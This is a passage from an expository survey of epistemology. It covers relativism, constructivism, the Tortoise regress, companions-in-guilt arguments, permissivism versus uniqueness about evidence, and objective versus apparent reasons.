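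This is a form of *constructivism*, the view that a creature's reasons follow from its own standpoint as a valuer or inquirer. A constructivist can accept that the ancient footprint made it probable that an animal had passed, but not that it was a reason for belief before any creature's standpoint made it one.

According to the handout, the argument about Ben has a gap. Ben could have ordinary, evidence-based beliefs about the principle that whatever makes a claim likely is a reason to believe it. He might treat a respected philosopher's testimony as evidence for the principle and still conclude that the principle is false. That would be a genuine belief, so people can be wrong about the principle. Street holds that constructivism about practical reasons is true from every standpoint, and *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that this is inconsistent with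 her constructivism about epistemic reasons. On the realist side, *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) argues that neither the argument from evolution nor the argument from belief does much to undermine realism.

### The Tortoise's demand

Constructivists make reasons depend on a standpoint. A cruder proposal is that premises support a conclusion only for people who accept that they do. Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue in 1895 that shows what is wrong with this. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise grant two premises:

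- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The conclusion, (Z), is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise asks why he should accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, but points out that Achilles now has three premises and needs him to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles then has to add E in the same way. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

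Suppose that A and B support Z only if the reasoner also accepts C. C is then a third premise, and by the same rule A, B and C support Z only if the reasoner accepts D. However many premises we add, the rule requires another, so nobody ever has support for anything. Anyone who thinks that people sometimes have support must therefore reject the rule. A and B entail Z without C as a further premise.

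For weaker kinds of support, an extra premise can make a difference, as the assumption about the stationmaster's lamp did. But the step from the evidence and assumptions together to the conclusion cannot always require another assumption.

The regress doesn't rule out every way that support could depend on people. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took Carroll's lesson to be that learning to infer means learning to *do* something. A constructivist or relativist can agree and say that support depends on our practice of inferring, not on a premise we accept. Similarly, someone can think that support varies with a person's prior without treating the prior as one more premise.

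The Tortoise can be a problem for realists too. If Achilles tells him that he really ought to accept Z, the Tortoise can write that down and ask what follows. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) raises a similar problem for Timothy Williamson's recent defence of realism about value: someone could know the normative facts and still wonder whether to consult them.

### Relativism and Boghossian's argument

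Fitelson compared support with velocity, and relativists about justification make a similar comparison. They hold that evidence justifies a belief only relative to a set of standards. Boghossian, in *Epistemic Relativism*, adds a clause to this view, that there are several incompatible sets of standards and no facts that make one more correct than the others. Without this clause, a relativist could hold that one set was the right one.

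The usual example is the dispute between Galileo, who trusted his telescope, and Cardinal Bellarmine, who trusted Scripture about the heavens. Bellarmine could defend relying on revelation only by citing the Bible, but Galileo could not have defended observation without observing, or induction without relying on its past successes. If each side can only argue in a circle, it may seem that each was justified by its own standards and that there is nothing more to say.

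Boghossian replied that Bellarmine did not have different basic standards, since he used his eyes to read the Bible and expected its text to be the same the next day. On Boghossian's account, Bellarmine and Galileo actually disagreed over whether ordinary evidence shows that the Bible is the word of God. In *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, MacFarlane answers that basic principles support only provisional conclusions, which people then have to weigh against one another. Someone who counts revelation among the basic principles can coherently ask for more observations before accepting a conclusion that contradicts Scripture. MacFarlane seems right, so Bellarmine can still serve as an example of someone with different basic standards.

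Boghossian mainly argues that relativism cannot be stated coherently. Suppose the town's standards include "A comet justifies expecting a failed harvest", and ours include its denial. If there are no facts about what justifies what, as the relativist says, then the town's principle is false. But then ours is true, and so more correct than the town's, which the relativist denies. The relativist could instead claim only that a comet justifies the expectation *relative to the town's standards*. An astronomer who thinks those standards absurd can agree, because the claim is only about what follows from them. It is no longer about whether anyone's belief is justified.

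Some relativists say that "A comet justifies expecting a failed harvest" is true relative to one set of standards and false relative to another. Boghossian replies that then the two sides would not disagree, any more than a person who says "It is hot" in Chicago disagrees with someone who says "It is not hot" in New York. Wright (2008), in *Fear of Relativism*, also argues that relative truth does not protect relativists from Boghossian's objections.

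Gideon Rosen's *The Case against Epistemic Relativism* explores how a determined relativist could respond. One option is to treat claims about what justifies a belief as incomplete. On this view, "A comet justifies expecting a failed harvest" is unfinished in the way "Tom is taller than" is, so neither it nor its denial is true until someone specifies the standards.

*Expressivists* give a more thorough answer. They hold that calling a belief justified expresses an attitude instead of describing a fact. For Allan Gibbard, to call something rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* notes that he later developed the view in terms of plans. Hartry Field's *Epistemology without metaphysics* combines expressivism with elements of relativism. If the town's standards and ours are policies for forming beliefs, neither set is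 true or false in any straightforward sense, so the falsity of theirs cannot make ours true. Someone who says that a comet justifies nothing is endorsing a policy, while an astronomer who merely reports the town's standards is not.

Field accepts that some policies are better than others relative to a goal, but doubts that there is a best one. For predicting harvests, the town's policy is worse than consulting the records, and this seems as much a fact as anything in the records. Field recognises that we need norms even to gather the facts we use to compare norms, so some circularity remains.

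A more modest relativist keeps a few universal norms, such as obeying the rules of probability and updating by Bayes' rule, but lets people start from any coherent prior. On this view Bellarmine, who began with great confidence in the literal truth of the Bible, needed stronger evidence than Galileo did to give up an Earth-centred universe. Boghossian accepts that this position is coherent but finds it implausible. He compares it to table manners, for which one universal rule, to follow local custom, is enough. Nobody thinks this rule is enough for the treatment of children, and he finds it just as hard to believe that any prior will do. MacFarlane asks critics to try writing down the missing norms. An obvious candidate is that people may generalise once they have observed a pattern often enough, but how often is enough depends on what they already believe.

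Boghossian's argument refutes relativists who treat all standards as claims and call them equally correct, but it does not refute Field or the modest relativist. The issue is still disputed. A report defended by Boghossian and Kwame Anthony Appiah called the case against relativism about knowledge "overwhelming". Brian Leiter (2026) objected, citing Carnap and Field as reasons for doubt.

### Companions in guilt

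Moral error theorists think that all our moral judgements are mistaken. In their view these judgements presuppose *categorical* reasons, which apply to people whatever they want and whatever their society's conventions are, and no such reasons exist. The *companions-in-guilt* argument answers as follows:

1. If there are no categorical reasons, there are no categorical reasons to believe anything.
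2. There are categorical reasons to believe some things, such as that the train leaves at 8:25.
3. So there are categorical reasons, and the error theorist's argument against moral ones fails.

Terence Cuneo argued in 2007 that denying the second premise has three unacceptable results. Nobody would have a reason to believe anything, including the error theory. No belief would be justified or unjustified. And there would be no valid arguments, since on Cuneo's account a valid argument offers premises as support for its conclusion.

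Error theorists such as Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer point out that a theory can be true even if there is no categorical reason to believe it. Streumer argues that we cannot fully believe the error theory about all normative judgements, and that this helps to explain why it seems so implausible. Olson allows *hypothetical* reasons, which depend on what a person wants. For example, a passenger who wants to catch the train has such a reason to rely on the departure board.

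Cowie presents a dilemma for the companions-in-guilt argument. If a categorical reason to believe something is more than evidential support, an error theorist can agree that the board makes it probable that the train leaves at 8:25, but deny that it gives anyone a categorical reason to believe this. That answers Cuneo's worry about valid arguments, because the support remains. If the reason is the support itself, it is just a fact about probability, which isn't mysterious. Error theorists mostly object to moral reasons because these seem impossible to explain in non-normative terms, and that objection would not apply to epistemic reasons. Either way, someone can reject moral reasons without giving up evidential support.

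In *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, Heathwood (2018) argues that epistemic reasons are facts about probability, although he is a moral realist and would have welcomed the companions-in-guilt argument. His test is whether someone who denies a proposed definition sounds confused. Even if we are convinced that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, a colleague who says that malicious pleasure is not good clearly understands the word "good", though she may be wrong. But suppose Sally sees wet streets and says that, given everything she knows, it very probably rained, but that it would not be reasonable for her to believe it did. She sounds as if she doesn't understand "reasonable". Heathwood concludes that being reasonable for someone to believe may be nothing more than being probable on their evidence, or something close to that.

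Critics have looked for counterexamples. Richard Rowland noted that being in his office today makes it slightly more likely that he will die there today, but hardly seems a reason to believe that he will. Heathwood thinks it is a reason, though a very weak one. Someone who believed, against all the evidence, that Rowland would die in his office would be even more irrational if Rowland were not there.

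Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou describe a visitor who seems to see a table but misses a small sign identifying it as a painting. They think Heathwood would have to call the visitor's belief unreasonable. Heathwood replies that words the visitor never read are not part of the visitor's evidence. Cuneo and Kyriacou's *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity* maintains that realists need not choose between the companions-in-guilt argument and tests like Heathwood's.

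A more serious difficulty is that "probable on the evidence" leaves out the prior. If Sally's own prior is the relevant one, then a person with a strange enough prior can reasonably take wet streets as a sign of sunshine. If it is the prior a *reasonable* person would have, the definition uses the word it was supposed to define. Cowie considers a version of this objection, that we can explain probabilities only in terms of what it is reasonable to believe. He answers that supporters of the companions-in-guilt argument would not want their argument to depend on a particular theory of probability. That is a fair reply to them, but the difficulty remains. Identifying reasons with probabilities works well for dice and harvest records, where we mostly agree on the probabilities, but it leaves the same question open for the first few emeralds.

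### Is objectivity itself normative?

Error theorists who reject reasons but keep support assume that support can be objective without any normative facts. Dasgupta, whose challenge to natural properties Sider tried to meet, now denies this in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* (2025). Dasgupta's first example is from football. Whether a striker is offside depends on where the players are, not on what anyone thinks, so the referee can be wrong. But people invented the offside rule, and in 1866 they used a different one. The judgement "The striker is offside" is therefore objective in its truth but not in its concepts. "Electrons are negatively charged" seems objective in both ways, because electrons and charge seem to be categories that exist whether or not we recognise them.

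On Lewis's view, concepts like these are the right ones because they pick out natural properties. Dasgupta renews his challenge by imagining a community of "Gruesters", who prefer "gratural" properties, such as grue. We say it is right to think in terms of natural properties, and they say it is "gright" to think in terms of gratural ones. Both statements are true, and neither depends on what anyone thinks. If the world itself makes our concepts better, there must be a further fact that makes naturalness matter and graturalness not. We could try to explain that fact by some other property of naturalness, but the Gruesters could cite a matching property of graturalness. So Dasgupta concludes that the fact must be normative and impossible to explain in other terms. He doesn't believe in such facts, so he doesn't believe in full objectivity.

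The argument applies directly to support. Let "support" be the relation given by a prior that expects green emeralds to stay green, and "grupport" the relation given by a prior that expects grue emeralds to stay grue. As with Fitelson's models, we can determine mathematically whether evidence supports or grupports a hypothesis, but not which relation to follow.

Clarke-Doane, in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, finds the same pattern in geometry. Euclid held that if two lines lean towards each other as they cross a third, they must eventually meet. In other consistent geometries they need not. If each geometry correctly describes its own kind of space, there are many facts that don't depend on us, but no single answer to whether the lines must meet. Clarke-Doane concludes that realism and objectivity, which people usually equate, are in tension.

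Dasgupta agrees that judgements can still be objective in the thin sense in which offside decisions are, though he thinks that without normative facts even the line between ourselves and the world is one we have drawn. The thin sense is enough for the claim that people do not make evidence support a conclusion by thinking that it does, but not for the claim that support has a special status in nature that grupport lacks.

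### Two towns with the same comet

Adding a second town makes the differences between these positions clear. The first town trusts its records but has not checked them. The second has studied the same records but treats comets as omens at the most basic level, much as Bellarmine treated Scripture. It says that prayer saved the harvest in the other eight comet years.

| Position | The town that has not checked its records | The town that treats comets as omens |
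|---|---|---|
| Realism | A comet gives no reason to expect failure, though everyone thinks it does | The same, and the town's standards are mistaken too |
| Epistemic reasons are facts about probability | A comet gives no reason, since it leaves the probability at one in five | The answer depends on which prior we use |
| Constructivism | A comet gives no reason, because the town is committed to following its records | A comet may be a reason for these people, if it follows from their standpoint |
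| Relativism | The town is wrong by its own standards | The town is right by its own standards and wrong by ours |
| Expressivism | The speaker can call the town wrong | The speaker can call this town wrong too, and is expressing a norm |
| Error theory | A comet does not raise the probability of failure, and nothing gives a categorical reason to believe anything | The same, if the records settle the probability |

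An expressivist can go further than the table suggests by saying that a comet would give no reason even if everyone, including the speaker, came to think it did. The expressivist is then expressing a norm against relying on comets that covers even situations where nobody accepts it. A realist can say the same sentence, but the two disagree about whether it describes a fact.

The error theorist can still give advice. People who want to predict harvests will do better with the records than with comets, so they have a hypothetical reason to use the records.

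Many everyday mistakes about what evidence supports are like the first town's. The doctors who misjudged the screening test presumably accepted the arithmetic that shows their mistake, so a relativist can call them wrong as readily as a realist can.

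## Can people with the same evidence reasonably disagree?

The town that treats comets as omens disagrees with us about how to read evidence, but specialists with the same training disagree too. Palaeontologists dispute whether the plates and spikes along the spine of *Stegosaurus* helped to control its temperature, protected it, or let members of the species recognise one another. Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, point out that the rival groups share their evidence, and see no reason to call any of them irrational.

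*Uniqueness* is the view that a body of evidence makes at most one attitude to a claim rational, whether that attitude is belief, disbelief, suspended judgement or a degree of confidence. *Permissivism* denies uniqueness, so it needs only some cases in which more than one attitude is rational. Permissivists can agree that there is just one rational degree of confidence that a fair coin will land tails. But uniqueness also implies that a given body of evidence makes at most one degree of confidence rational for the claim that scientists will bring back the Tasmanian tiger before 2035. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, uses this example to show how much uniqueness demands.

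The demand for precision is a problem for permissivists as well as for defenders of uniqueness. If any confidence from 60% to 80% is rational, *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* objects, permissivists have to explain why 80% is rational and 80.1% isn't. They could say that the boundary is vague, a reply the paper rejects. But defenders of uniqueness make a similar appeal to indeterminacy. Greco and Hedden suggest in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* that there may be exactly one rational attitude even when it is indeterminate which one.

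### Support and rational attitudes

In *Plausible Permissivism*, Titelbaum and Kopec distinguish two uniqueness claims. The first is that evidence supports a hypothesis to one definite degree, and the second is that everyone with that evidence must take the same attitude to the hypothesis.

One can accept the claim about support and reject the claim about people. Suppose the evidence supports a diagnosis to a degree of exactly 0.7. No doctor could work this out to two decimal places, so a doctor who is 68% confident may be perfectly rational. People may also differ about how much support is enough for belief. Smith describes Thomas Kelly's suggestion, based on William James, that rational people can give different weights to gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones. If so, two doctors might agree that a diagnosis is 80% likely, but one might believe it while the other suspends judgement.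 In both examples, the degree of support is the same for everyone.

The reverse position is that everyone with the same evidence must take the same attitude, even though there is no fact about what the evidence supports. This position needs an argument, because it is unclear what would make any one attitude required. Perhaps people need common rules for forming beliefs, as drivers need to keep to the same side of the road. Uniqueness would then rest on a useful convention.

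Titelbaum and Kopec also reject uniqueness about support, because they think support short of entailment is usually relative to a prior or some other set of standards. For Demircioğlu (*In Defense of Conditional Uniqueness*, 2021), this is the real point of dispute. Demircioğlu argues that *if* evidence alone determines what is rational, uniqueness is true, and that permissivists can accept this conditional because they deny that evidence alone determines what is rational.

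A permissivist of this kind can still say that each person's evidence and standards together allow only one rational response. This answers an objection in Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose one juror is rationally 60% confident that the defendant is guilty, and another is rationally 40% confident on the same evidence. A new witness then gives them reason to raise their confidence to about 77% and 60%, respectively. White asks why the first juror shouldn't ignore the witness and stay at 60%, if 60% is now rational for the second. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that the first juror's own standards require her to raise her confidence. The jurors may have different standards, but neither can switch standards whenever it suits her.

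### White's pills

In White's best-known argument, a juror thinks the evidence permits her to believe that the defendant is guilty and also permits her to believe that he is innocent. She has two pills, one for each belief, and either would make her hold it. Taking a pill at random is clearly a bad way to find out whether he is guilty, and if she remembered doing it, she couldn't sensibly keep the belief. But if careful thought could just as rationally lead her to either verdict, thinking seems no better than taking a pill. White concludes that she should suspend judgement, in which case the evidence didn't permit both beliefs.

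Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, replies that the two methods look equally good only from a neutral standpoint, which the juror does not occupy. The juror has her own standards for getting from evidence to beliefs, and part of having them is regarding them as reliable. If a pill changed her belief but not her standards, she might end up with a belief that her standards count against. If it changed her standards too, she would be content afterwards, but she doesn't now think the new standards are as likely as her current ones to lead her to the truth. Either way, she has a reason to prefer looking at the evidence. She can't show that her standards are reliable without relying on them, but Schoenfield points out that a believer in uniqueness faces the same problem.

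This makes permissivism coherent, but it has drawbacks. The juror has to think that another juror's verdict is just as rational as her own but less likely to be true. Smith, citing David Christensen, finds this odd because it implies that the juror has some way of reaching the truth besides responding rationally to her evidence. The juror also has no way to step back and question her own standards. The people who treat comets as omens could defend themselves in the same way.

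White also worries about how people come to have their standards. He imagines choosing between two universities, knowing that one would teach him standards that lead to a certain conclusion and the other, standards that lead to its denial. Titelbaum and Kopec mention a similar real case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wrote that people of his generation held different views about the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact depending on whether they had studied at Harvard or Oxford.

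Titelbaum and Kopec answer that luck also determines what evidence people have, and that this bothers nobody. White himself describes learning the year of David Hume's birth by opening a book at random. Titelbaum and Kopec think acquiring standards by luck is equally harmless, provided that most of the standards a person might have acquired are reliable.

### The reasoning room

To show how this could work, Titelbaum and Kopec imagine ten people in a room who have the same evidence but different ways of reasoning about it. They consider a long series of yes-or-no questions. Each time, nine of them reach the right answer and one reaches the wrong answer. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, but over time each person is wrong on 10% of the questions.

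Suppose you are in the room, and your reasoning leads you to answer "yes". You know you are right 90% of the time, so you can be 90% confident, even though you are certain that someone in the room disagrees. A pill chosen at random would give you the right answer only half the time.

Now you pick another person at random and ask for her answer. When you are right, eight of the other nine people agree with you. When you are wrong, none of them do. So 100 questions would typically turn out like this:

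| | She agrees | She disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| You are right | 80 | 10 |
| You are wrong | 0 | 10 |

If she agrees, you can be certain of your answer. If she disagrees, your confidence should fall to 50%, since you are right in 10 of those 20 cases. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(yes | she disagrees) = (0.9 × 1/9) / (0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.5

So even people who think others can rationally disagree with them may have to change their minds when someone does. Titelbaum and Kopec think real situations can be similar. Groups that make forecasts for the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, analyse roughly the same evidence in different ways and could easily be about equally reliable.

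A defender of uniqueness can reply that the people in the room don't have the same evidence, because each knows only the result of her own reasoning. Titelbaum and Kopec object that someone who *wrongly* judged that the evidence supported "yes" would then make "yes" reasonable to believe just by making that mistake. The track record makes this less absurd than it sounds, because each person's answer is like a reading from an instrument that is right 90% of the time. Someone outside the room who heard only that answer could also be 90% confident of it. If all ten people announced their answers, everyone would know which was right. The room is therefore not an example of people who know all of one another's results and still reasonably disagree.

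The story also leaves open what the shared evidence supports. The evidence may always support the true answer, in which case whoever disagrees with the others has made a mistake. Or there may be no fact about what it supports apart from each person's standards. The answers and track records would be the same either way, so although the story is a good reply to White's pill example, it doesn't show that permissivism is true.

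### Deferring to other people's judgement

Greco and Hedden defend uniqueness, the view that people with the same evidence can't rationally disagree. They start from the fact that we call people's beliefs rational partly to indicate whom to trust. They propose that if you judge someone's belief to be rational, and you have no relevant evidence that the person lacks, you should adopt it. Suppose two geologists have the same evidence about a volcano, but one is 30% confident that it will erupt this year and the other is 70% confident. If you judge both to be rational and have no relevant evidence that they lack, you should be both 30% and 70% confident, which is impossible.

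A permissivist can answer that you know what both geologists think, while each of them may not know what the other thinks. Perhaps the geologists should settle on the same figure once they learn of each other's views. Greco and Hedden call this a concession, since it means that people who share all their evidence, including one another's initial verdicts, must agree. But they accept that it falls short of full uniqueness, because two geologists who had never heard of each other might still rationally differ.

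Greco and Hedden also argue that permissivism gives us no motive to defer to experts. Suppose a geologist gives more weight to simplicity than you do, so you would have drawn a different conclusion from her evidence. It is then unclear why you should adopt her conclusion. If uniqueness is true, a rational expert's conclusion is the one you would have reached by reasoning well from her evidence.

Titelbaum and Kopec reply that you can defer to someone by moving towards her view without fully adopting it. In the reasoning room, another person's answer can lower your confidence from 90% to 50% even though she uses different standards, because you know her standards are reliable. This seems a better account of why we listen to experts. A weather forecaster with an excellent record deserves our trust even if we would weigh the data differently.

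Greco and Hedden also argue from planning. You believe that the Democrats will win an election, and you must bet on the result next week. A pill would make you believe that the Republicans will win. If you think either belief is rational on your evidence, it seems you shouldn't mind taking the pill, but you expect that taking it would lose you money. A permissivist who trusts her own standards, as Schoenfield recommends, would refuse it. She would then give up the link that Greco and Hedden want between calling a belief rational and being prepared to hold it. She could still use "rational" for other purposes, such as distinguishing a juror who thought hard and disagreed from one who slept through the trial.

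In any case, we can't easily infer the nature of support from the use of a word. Smith makes this point about a related argument by Sinan Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz, who think that uniqueness best explains why it is valuable to call beliefs rational. Even if the practice would work best under uniqueness, it may not work as well as it could. Smith adds that a community that uses several methods is less likely to converge on the same falsehood. An expressivist could also accept Greco and Hedden's rule about deference without believing in facts about support, because the rule is only about what we commit ourselves to when we call a belief rational.

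### Two detectives

Tokhadze relies on a weaker assumption and reaches a weaker conclusion, arguing against *extreme* permissivism, the view that the same evidence can permit both belief and disbelief. Suppose two detectives have the same evidence and suspend judgement about whether John committed a crime. They then learn something new. According to Tokhadze, extreme permissivism implies that one of them could now rationally believe that John is guilty while the other rationally believes that he is innocent.

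The evidence can justify the first detective's new belief only if it makes guilt more probable, and the second's only if it makes guilt less probable. By the likelihood theorem, the first detective must then think the evidence more likely if John is guilty than if he is innocent, and the second must think the opposite. If Relational Objectivity is true, rational people with the same background evidence cannot differ in this way, so the evidence can't raise the probability of guilt for one detective and lower it for the other.

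The argument allows milder disagreement. In Tokhadze's example, Salome starts out 25% confident that John is guilty and Naomi starts out 40% confident. Suppose the new evidence is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Salome's odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3, or about 57%, and Naomi's rise from 2:3 to 8:3, or about 73%. If belief requires more than 70% confidence, Naomi should believe that John is guilty and Salome should still suspend judgement, even though they agree on how strongly the new evidence supports his guilt.

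"John is innocent" covers several possibilities, so the detectives could disagree about how likely the evidence is if he is innocent, just as Ann and Ben disagreed about their die. Tokhadze replies that when there is no objective answer to which hypothesis makes the evidence more likely, nobody should believe or disbelieve the hypothesis on that evidence. A permissivist may find this too strict.

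The argument also applies only to people who start by suspending judgement. Suppose one detective starts out 10% confident that John is guilty and another starts out 90% confident, and they find evidence that is twice as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. They move to about 18% and 95%, so they still hold opposite views, though they agree about which way the evidence points. Tokhadze doubts that permissivists would want to rely on such cases, since they usually trace disagreement to different ways of evaluating the evidence. But a permissivist who accepts any coherent prior might be willing to rely on them.

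### What disagreement shows about support

Philosophers often cite divided juries to defend permissivism. But jurors bring different experience to a trial, so, as Alvin Goldman has pointed out, they may not have the same evidence. Schoenfield doubts that this explains every case, because palaeontologists get most of their relevant evidence from the same books and papers. If the layout of Ohio grocery stores could count as evidence about dinosaurs, it would be hard to say that a palaeontologist had more relevant evidence than a philosopher who had shopped there. Smith mentions another explanation, from Nathan Ballantyne. When we call the jurors reasonable, we may mean they are generally sensible people, and sensible people sometimes form irrational beliefs.

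If there is a fact about what the evidence supports, disagreement sets a minimum on how often people get it wrong. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question with a right answer, one of them is wrong. So if two judges disagree in 20% of such cases, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, and at least one of them must be wrong in at least 10% of cases. (Any two people in the reasoning room disagree on exactly 20% of the questions, and each is wrong on 10%.) However often the judges disagree, there may still be a right answer that some of them miss. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* describes an uncomfortable consequence of uniqueness. Philosophers constantly disagree over shared evidence, so if uniqueness is true, many of them must be responding to it irrationally, and it is hard to say who.

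We can apply the likelihood test to disagreement. Suppose careful people pool their evidence, check one another's reasoning and still disagree about what the evidence supports. Such disagreement is more likely if there is no fact about support than if there is a fact that careful people can usually detect, so it counts against there being a fact of that kind. Ramsey therefore had some reason to object that people agreed so little about Keynes's relations. But the disagreement is much weaker evidence against a fact that is hard to detect, since careful people make mistakes on hard questions. Agreement can also be misleading, because it may come from shared instincts. Titelbaum and Kopec add that accumulated evidence may have removed many of the differences between people's priors.

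It also matters what people disagree about. Salome and Naomi reach different verdicts on John without disagreeing about support. Ann and Ben do disagree about support, though neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. A defender of uniqueness about support has to say that at least one of them started from the wrong prior. If that is true, counting how many people share each prior would not be enough to show whose is wrong.

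## Can a belief be reasonable for someone when nothing supports it?

A belief can be reasonable from a person's standpoint even when nothing supports it. People who are wrong about what their evidence supports have often thought about it carefully, and if a bad argument looks good enough, it may be sensible to believe its conclusion. It can also be sensible to doubt something that the evidence strongly supports, as it was for the juror whom Sherlock Holmes misled, so a belief can have support without being reasonable from the person's standpoint.

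### Four cases with a coin

Suppose Nina knows that a coin is fair and that no toss affects any other.

| Case | Nina's situation | Claim | Does her evidence support it? | Is it reasonable from her standpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support that she sees | She knows that the first of three tosses landed heads and the third landed tails, and has worked out what follows | "At some point, heads came immediately before tails" | Yes | Yes |
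| Support that she misses | She knows the same facts, but thinks the answer depends on the second toss | The same claim | Yes | No |
| Apparent support | The coin has landed heads five times in a row, and a respected lecturer has persuaded her that tails is due | "The next toss will probably land tails" | No | Arguably |
| Neither | The coin has just landed heads | "It will rain tomorrow" | No | No |

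In the first two cases, Nina doesn't know how the second toss landed. If it landed heads, the second and third tosses were heads then tails. If it landed tails, the first and second tosses were heads then tails. Her evidence therefore entails the claim and raises its probability from 1/2 to 1. When neither Nina nor anyone around her has thought to consider the two possibilities in turn, the evidence supports the claim just as strongly, but she would be guessing if she believed it.

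The lecturer argues that heads and tails even out in the long run, so tails has to catch up. The premise is true, but this doesn't require extra tails, because enough later tosses make the five heads a tiny share of the total. If the next 1,000 tosses include 500 heads, the total will be 505 heads out of 1,005, or about 50.2%. The probability of tails on the next toss is still 1/2.

People who accept a bad argument usually have some other evidence for its conclusion. A chatbot's good record, for example, supports its answer even when the answer cites a useless link. But the lecturer's word doesn't support Nina's belief, because she already knows that the coin is fair and that the tosses don't affect one another. Given those facts, every coherent prior makes the probability of tails 1/2, whatever the lecturer thinks. So if her belief is reasonable, it is reasonable even though nothing supports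 it.

Not everyone would accept that Nina's belief is reasonable. Lasonen Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, imagines that all the top logicians vouch for the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and that someone has been manipulated into finding it valid. An example of the fallacy is "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained." A wet street supports the claim that it rained but doesn't entail it. She finds it highly implausible that beliefs formed by this rule would be reasonable. That seems right for someone who just finds the fallacy attractive. Nina's belief has a better claim to being reasonable if we describe her as trusting a qualified teacher, because that habit usually leads people to the truth.

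### Objective and apparent reasons

An *objective reason* is a fact that counts in favour of a belief or an action. An *apparent reason* is something that would be an objective reason if things were as they appear to the person. Christensen (2021), in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, describes a nurse who has excellent evidence that a bottle contains medicine and gives some to a patient, but someone has secretly replaced the medicine with poison. The nurse had an apparent reason to give it to the patient and an objective reason not to.

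The nurse and Nina made different mistakes. The nurse's evidence supports the belief that the bottle contains medicine, although the belief is false. Nina is right about the five heads, but wrong to think that they make tails more likely. Philosophers who discuss misleading appearances mostly have cases like the nurse's in mind, and what they say about false beliefs doesn't automatically apply to unsupported ones.

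When Nina discovers her mistake, she will think that the five heads were never a reason to expect tails, not that they used to be one and no longer are. That suggests she was trying to judge what the evidence supports, and not only how it seemed to her.

### Does justification depend on the facts?

In *Guided by the Truth*, Whiting distinguishes two views about what people should believe. *Objectivists* hold that it depends on the facts, including facts the person cannot know. *Perspectivists* hold that it depends only on what is accessible to the person, such as their evidence. This dispute is separate from objectivism about support, since someone can think there are objective facts about support and still think people should respond only to the evidence they have.

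McHugh and Way, in *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, give the example of a doctor whose evidence all indicates that drug A will cure a patient and drug B will kill her. In fact, A will kill her and B will cure her. Some objectivists say that the doctor may believe something if and only if it is true, so she may believe that B is the cure. Perspectivists typically say that she may believe whatever her evidence sufficiently supports, so she may believe that A is the cure.

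McHugh and Way point out that a perspectivist can allow for misleading evidence about what one's evidence supports. If only the evidence itself has to be accessible, Nina is justified in believing the claim about heads coming before tails, even when she can't see why it is true, but not in believing that tails is due. If justification instead depends on how the evidence *appears* to bear on a claim, she is justified in believing that tails is due but not the claim about heads coming before tails. Only this second kind of perspectivism allows a belief to be justified when nothing supports it.

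Littlejohn (2016), in *Objectivism and Subjectivism in Epistemology*, defends a strict objectivism on which a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. So two people could reason in exactly the same way from identical appearances, and only one of them could have a justified belief. One of Littlejohn's arguments concerns punishment. Suppose that Ruth, a judge, has excellent evidence against Agnes, who has been framed.

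1. Ruth ought not to punish Agnes, because Agnes is innocent.
2. People who believe that they ought to do something ought either to do it or to give up the belief.
3. Ruth ought not to do it, so she ought not to believe that she ought to punish Agnes.
4. Her false belief is therefore unjustified, however good her evidence.
5. The best explanation is that no false belief is justified.

Littlejohn supports the first step by considering what happens if Ruth punishes Agnes and later learns the truth. Ruth then has a duty to make amends that other people who could help Agnes don't have. Littlejohn takes this to show that Ruth wronged Agnes. An opponent could say that Ruth owes Agnes something for harming her, even though the punishment was permissible at the time. Littlejohn replies that we don't owe the same for every similar harm we cause, but the opponent can answer that deliberately punishing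 someone is a special way of causing harm.

Someone could also resist the last step by saying that our obligations shift to match our justified beliefs. On this view, Ruth really ought to punish Agnes. Littlejohn objects that shifting obligations can conflict. Suppose Ruth knows that she must return a ring to Anna and has good evidence that the woman in the blue coat is Anna, but the woman is someone else. Ruth would then have to give the same ring to both women.

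Even if Littlejohn is right, the nurse's belief about the bottle is literally reasonable, because the evidence sufficiently supports it. It is unjustified in his sense only because it is false. His kind of justification therefore requires more than support, and much more than being reasonable from a person's standpoint.

### Must a norm be able to guide us?

Perspectivists often argue that a norm should be able to guide people, which it can't do if it depends on facts they have no way of knowing. McHugh and Way discuss a doctor with three drugs for a minor skin complaint. She knows that one of drugs A and B would cure the patient completely and the other would kill the patient, but she doesn't know which is which. Drug C would only relieve the symptoms. Prescribing C is clearly sensible, yet on an objectivist view the doctor knows that she ought to prescribe one of the others. If knowingly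 doing what you ought not to do is always irrational, the objectivist has to say that prescribing C is irrational.

Objectivists can reply that it is sometimes rational to do what you know you ought not to do, if the alternative is to risk something much worse. McHugh and Way think the doctor would more naturally conclude that she ought to prescribe C because the others are too risky. They also think that an objective "ought" matters less if people can rationally ignore it.

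Whiting examines another of McHugh and Way's arguments, this one about belief. Patty sees that the streets are wet and concludes that it is raining. If the objectivist is right, her belief is permissible because it is raining. But Patty bases her belief on the wet streets, which don't explain why it is raining. So the fact that makes her belief permissible doesn't seem to guide her, even though she is reasoning well.

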